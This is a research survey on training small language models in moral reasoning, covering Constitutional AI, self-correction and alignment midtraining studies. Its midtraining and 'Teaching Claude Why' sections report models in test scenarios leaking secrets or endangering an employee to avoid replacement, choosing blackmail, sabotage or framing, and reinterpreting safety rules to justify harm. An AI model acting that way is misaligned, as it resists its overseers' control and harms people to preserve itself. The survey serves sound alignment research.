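Most newer tests give moral questions to models that weren't trained for the task and measure how well they answer. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) tested 12 open models on four datasets, including one built from GPT-4's labels in Value Kaleidoscope. The models answered either with a label alone or after reasoning in steps. In the "first principles" version, the model sets out the basic facts and premises before reaching a verdict. The table shows F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms, for three Llama 3 models. Random guessing would score about 50.

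| Dataset | 3B: label only → with steps | 8B: label only → with steps | 70B: label only → with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 51.3 → 54.8 | 66.4 → 70.2 | 78.0 → 78.7 |
| UniMoral | 55.1 → 62.6 | 62.4 → 66.9 | 69.6 → 74.4 |
| MoralCoT | 55.8 → 61.8 | 59.2 → 65.7 | 52.0 → 70.7 |
| ETHICS (duties) | 50.7 → 53.1 | 53.8 → 66.4 | 63.3 → 74.9 |

The paper is inconsistent about which models gain most from the steps, saying in one place that small models benefit disproportionately and in another that larger ones benefit more. For these three models, the average gain rises with size, from 4.9 to 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the 70-billion-parameter model's average depends heavily on MoralCoT, which has only 148 cases.

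A 3-billion-parameter model can learn the Value Kaleidoscope task, although the Llama of that size seems barely able to do it. A Flan-T5 student of the same size, trained on such labels, agreed with GPT-4 80.8% of the time while choosing among three options instead of two. The 770-million-parameter student agreed 79.2% of the time, about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama did by prompting. The small Llama may also have had less training in following instructions, since the paper calls the two larger Llamas "Instruct" models but not this one.

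Results from other model families further weaken the evidence for a link with size. Reasoning steps raised Olmo-7B's score from 62.6 to 78.3, almost level with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But they lowered the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo from 74.7 to 72.9, and that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from 75.9 to 71.9.

Chakraborty and colleagues also counted the small Llama's correct answers by label. Without reasoning steps, it did well when the right answer was "Support", the more common label, and poorly when it was "Oppose". It seems to have been answering "Support" by default. When it reasoned from first principles, it got more "Oppose" cases right and fewer "Support" cases, so part of the effect was to shift the default. The overall score still rose a little, so the model had also become slightly better at telling the cases apart.

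Training the 3-billion-parameter model helped more. The researchers had the 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model write out their reasoning and verdicts, then fine-tuned the smaller model on their output, including 40,000 examples from Value Kaleidoscope. Its accuracy rose substantially on all three datasets, and it now did well on both labels.

The verdicts improved, but it is less clear that the reasoning did. One printed example asks whether well-being supports removing a tumor. The original model begins with "Removing a tumor from a tumor", rambles about side effects and concludes "Oppose". The two fine-tuned versions repeat this passage almost word for word, including the mistake, and then add a sensible ending in favor of the operation. A model that had learned to weigh the considerations would presumably have written a different passage.

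## Small models trained on written principles and reasons

The small Llama that learned to approve of removing a tumor had trained on written reasoning as well as verdicts, yet it repeated its old mistakes before reaching the right answer. Developers can also train a model on the principle behind the verdicts and the reasons for it. In theory this should help with confounded data, because stating the principle can make clear whether the judge cares about length or about ignored interests. The principle is less useful to a model that cannot tell when it applies. For example, a model trained on "Consider people whose interests nobody has mentioned" can apply it to the siblings' father only if it notices that nobody has asked him.

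### Models that critique their own answers

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human labels with a short list of written principles. A model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer against a principle, rewrites it, and trains on the rewritten answers. A second stage trains the model on AI feedback based on written principles. Anthropic's original model had about 52 billion parameters.

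Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested the critique and rewriting on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models without training them, so the results show what the models could already do with a principle. They chose versions with refusal behavior suppressed so that any improvement would not come from earlier safety training. On 90 harmful requests, most of the models cut their harmful answers by more than half. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did best, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B did about equally well.

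Qwen 2.5 7B improved only a little. It often failed to notice that its first answer was harmful, and some of its rewrites were worse than the originals. The four models were nearly the same size, so size cannot explain this. Chacón Menke and Tan acknowledge that suppressing Qwen's refusals may have damaged its ability to detect harm. Some of the models' failed rewrites only added a warning to the harmful content, copying a surface feature of a safe answer.

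In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) put Llama 3 8B through both training stages, with GPT-4o as the judge in the second. The share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn of the conversations, where the score dropped by a full point.

The trained model also ended some answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the model's own rewrites, many of which contained repeated emojis, and argued that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the capacity to tell such noise from content. The experiment does not test that explanation, because Zhang did not train a larger model on the same rewrites, and Anthropic's model learned from different ones, with a different method in the second stage. Removing the emojis before training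 would have been a simple check, but Zhang left it for later work. A small model may still be at a disadvantage in this method, because it learns from the flaws in training data it wrote itself.

### Self-correction below 22 billion parameters

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked models to avoid harmful outputs and found that this began to work at 22 billion parameters. They believe models of this size can both follow instructions and learn complex concepts of harm, such as stereotyping.

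A year later, *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) found the ability in Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers ran two tests of social stereotyping on seven models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters. Instructing the models to avoid bias helped all those with at least 3.8 billion parameters but none of the three with 1 billion or fewer. On one test, Phi-3 did better than Llama 2 70B with and without the instruction. The researchers credit Phi-3's safety training. The three smallest models came from other families, so the results don't establish a general threshold at 3.8 billion.

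Smaller models needed more explicit instructions than larger ones. When the researchers replaced a general request to avoid bias with one about occupational stereotypes, the smaller models improved further, while the 70-billion-parameter model gained little because it was already doing very well. Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters scored perfectly when told to answer with "they". Only the largest consistently did better when asked to explain how to avoid stereotypes before answering.

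However, a model can pass both tests with a default answer. One test has the model supply a pronoun and counts only forms of "they" as fair. Liu, Xue and colleagues used only those questions from the other test whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the noncommittal option whenever a prompt mentions bias would get full marks without recognizing any stereotypes. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are not morally sensitive and do not use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves.

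### One set of examples, two values

Self-correction needs an instruction in every prompt. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) instead put the principles into the training data. A Model Spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a Model Spec and the reasons for it, after pretraining and before fine-tuning. Training on pretraining-style text at this stage is called midtraining.

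The simplest experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a set of opinions about cheese. One copy was trained on documents that explained the opinions by a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a preference for American things. Both were then trained on the same chats, in which an assistant prefers, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these wider preferences less strongly.

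The examples alone therefore did not determine the value, and an 8-billion-parameter model could use a stated reason to interpret them. This is good evidence that written reasons can resolve ambiguity that verdicts leave open. It is weaker evidence about subtle judgments, because telling a cheap object from an expensive one is easy.

Li and colleagues also tested two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models as company email agents. In the test, the agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) retested the same models. The table shows how often the agents took harmful actions.

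| Model and study | Original model | Fine-tuned on examples with reasoning | Documents first, then the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, Li and colleagues | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5, Baines and colleagues | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen 3, Li and colleagues | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen 3, Baines and colleagues | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen 2.5. For Qwen 3, most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning examples. Li and colleagues found that with enough of these examples, the model did about as well without the documents. Baines and colleagues found the method much less resistant to examples that contradict the principles than the original paper had suggested, although they had to recreate those examples.

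### The same documents at four model sizes

Baines and colleagues ran the clearest test of the effect of model size. In their invented shipping trade, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter that favors qualified crews that have had less work, or choose the cheapest crew. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, while control models read unrelated text. All the models then trained on 8,192 example assignments. In the ambiguous examples, the cheapest crew is also the one the charter favors, but in the test cases these are different crews.

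The table shows how often each model followed the charter in the test. The three Gemma models had a midtraining budget of 50 million tokens, and GLM-4.5-Air had 190 million.

| Model | Unrelated text, ambiguous examples | Charter documents, ambiguous examples | Unrelated text, 2% of examples clearly favor the charter | Unrelated text, all examples clearly favor the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
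| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 12% | 11% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 62% | 84% | 97% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 37% | 90% | 77% | 98% |

The 4-billion-parameter model learned the charter almost perfectly when every example required it, so it could represent the rules. But neither the documents nor a few clear examples stopped it from choosing the cheapest crew. Price is the easier feature because the model only has to compare totals, while the charter requires several comparisons in a fixed order. The larger models switched to the charter after 164 clear examples. In the grammar tests by Warstadt and colleagues, models with less pretraining were similarly slow to stop relying on surface features.

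The comparison is imperfect because the 164 examples for the smallest model came from an earlier selection that covered the charter's rules unevenly, and each figure comes from a single training run. Baines and colleagues conclude that the documents never influenced the smallest model, but one of their results suggests a partial effect. The model followed the charter 26% of the time when trained on both the charter documents and the 164 clear examples, compared with 11% when trained on the clear examples alone. The documents may have made the examples easier to learn from, even though they changed nothing by themselves.

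In the larger models, the effect of the documents was easy to undo. When 2% of the ambiguous examples instead favored the cheapest crew, GLM's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model about its principles is a poor way to find out whether it acts on them.

Much of the documents' benefit also came from the examples in them. About half of the documents worked through specific cases. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with general descriptions, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter 37% of the time instead of 65%. They also tested two rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Charter documents helped the models follow these rules, but not dependably, raising the 27-billion-parameter model's rate from 26% to 37% and GLM's from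 19% to 53%.

The charter is an arbitrary procedure, so these results provide little evidence about moral perception. Studies closer to real values also give mixed results. According to Baines and colleagues, an earlier study of midtraining on constitutional documents found benefits in several settings, but after fine-tuning the benefits were weaker when a model had to resist pressure or handle a conflict.

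OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports even less success. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on documents about misbehaving ones. After reasoning training, the two copies differed on questions close to the documents but not, on average, on agentic tasks. In chat tests, both usually did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. Training on documents about AI behavior may have mattered more than whether the behavior described was good or bad.

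### Whether reasons add anything to examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on good behavior alone with training on good behavior and the reasons for it. The main model was Claude Sonnet 4, whose size Anthropic has not published. In test scenarios that let it blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, the model took the harmful option 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined similar opportunities lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

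In a much smaller training set, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. Advising a person is quite unlike acting as an agent, so the model had probably learned more than which action to avoid in a familiar scenario.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the reasons, because the researchers got the better examples by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty. These instructions can change an answer's tone and quality as well as its reasoning. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Claude did not revise each answer against the relevant part of its constitution, training on the advice left the rate of harmful choices at 19%.

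Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote and revised this advice itself, so it was learning to do by default what it could already do when asked. A small model would more often learn from a larger one, whose reasons may be as hard for it to imitate as the long mathematical solutions discussed under distillation. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how model size affects their methods.

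Li and colleagues isolated the effect of reasons more carefully. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced harmful behavior. Models sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen 2.5, this fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons, and for Qwen 3 from 6% to 2% and 0%. The second and third versions were equally long, so the extra benefit of the reasons did not come from extra text. The smaller models of Liu, Xue and colleagues did best with the most exact instruction, so a small model might depend more on subrules, but Li and colleagues did not compare subrules with reasons below 32 billion parameters.

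Other comparisons control less well for the amount of text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares training on documents about compassion with training on questions and answers on the same theme. The model given documents trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens. The model given questions and answers trained on only 0.19 million, because only the assistant's short answers counted toward its training. Any advantage for the documents could come from this 27-fold difference.

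A model could also learn to recite one set of principles without learning to apply principles in general. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tries to prevent this by pairing each training prompt with a randomly chosen set of principles, and it tests the model on principles it has not seen. The same design would suit an experiment on small models, since a single default answer is unlikely to satisfy principles that change from prompt to prompt.

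### Principles from the start of pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, introduced principles even earlier, during pretraining. They had a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, assessing the text up to that point against a written constitution. They included these comments throughout pretraining for one model, only in the last phase for another, and not at all for a third. They then gave all three models the same fine-tuning.

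At 3 billion parameters, the model whose training included the comments throughout was best at picking the answer that complied with the constitution. In moral dilemmas that its training had not targeted, it ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. It also chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without comments.

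In a 1.7-billion-parameter version, the comments again improved constitution-following. But the model's priorities were like those of the 3-billion-parameter models without early comments, and it chose the risky option only about two points less often than its own control. One reading is that a smaller model can learn what the constitution requires without adopting the values behind it. However, the smaller model was also trained on less data, even for its size. It had 100 billion tokens, or about 59 per parameter, while the larger one had 500 billion, or about 167 per parameter. The weaker result could therefore come from lower capacity, less training, or both. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the full 500 billion tokens would help separate these explanations.

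The content of the comments did matter at the smaller size. When Minder and colleagues replaced the first-person comments with third-person ones or summaries, constitution-following fell nearly to the level of a model without comments, so adding more text about each document was not enough.

Performance on the dilemmas improved only when the answers used in later fine-tuning resembled the comments from pretraining. In another test, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had read comments throughout pretraining still cited that article about a fifth as often as it did after full fine-tuning. The model without comments never cited it, so some of what the first model had read in pretraining carried over without further examples.

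Minder and colleagues tested choices between listed options, measuring the probability a model gave each one, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The preference for truthfulness may not carry over to the advice a 3-billion-parameter model would write.

### Which values move together

Training on one value can change others that nobody mentioned. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They used Olmo 3 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models of 8 and 30 billion, and trained separate copies on individual values, either with DPO or by imitation. They then gave each copy scenarios in which two values conflict. If a model acts on a value in a share a of the relevant scenarios before training and a′ after it, the transfer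 to that value is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rises

(a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 40% to 70% gives 0.5, because training closed half of the gap to 100%. A fall from 40% to 20% gives −0.5.

The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted the measured transfer between them, with a correlation of only 0.05. The best predictors compared the model's internal states, or the changes that training would make to those states, on answers that support and oppose each value. These reached a correlation of 0.45, about half of the 0.89 that the researchers estimate is possible for this kind of measure. A developer therefore cannot assume that training on one principle will strengthen another just because the two are worded similarly.

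Grouping a larger set of 266 values by these internal similarities gave four clusters: supportive relationships, careful reasoning and good work, the welfare of society and third parties, and honesty and professional standards. Kindness to the user and concern for an absent third party fall into different clusters, so training a small model to be supportive toward the two siblings might not make it any better at considering their father, although this experiment did not test such a case.

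Size made little difference to how the models related the values to one another. After DPO, the patterns of similarity between values in the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models had a correlation of 0.92, and those in the two Qwen models had a correlation of 0.93. This is encouraging for small models, but two models can relate values in the same way and still differ in how well they recognize them in a particular case. The smallest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold at 1 or 3 billion.

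Some combinations of values were also more stable than others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to its trained behavior. Models tended to recover better when the values in their set had more similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between the values' written descriptions was only 0.12 and not statistically significant.
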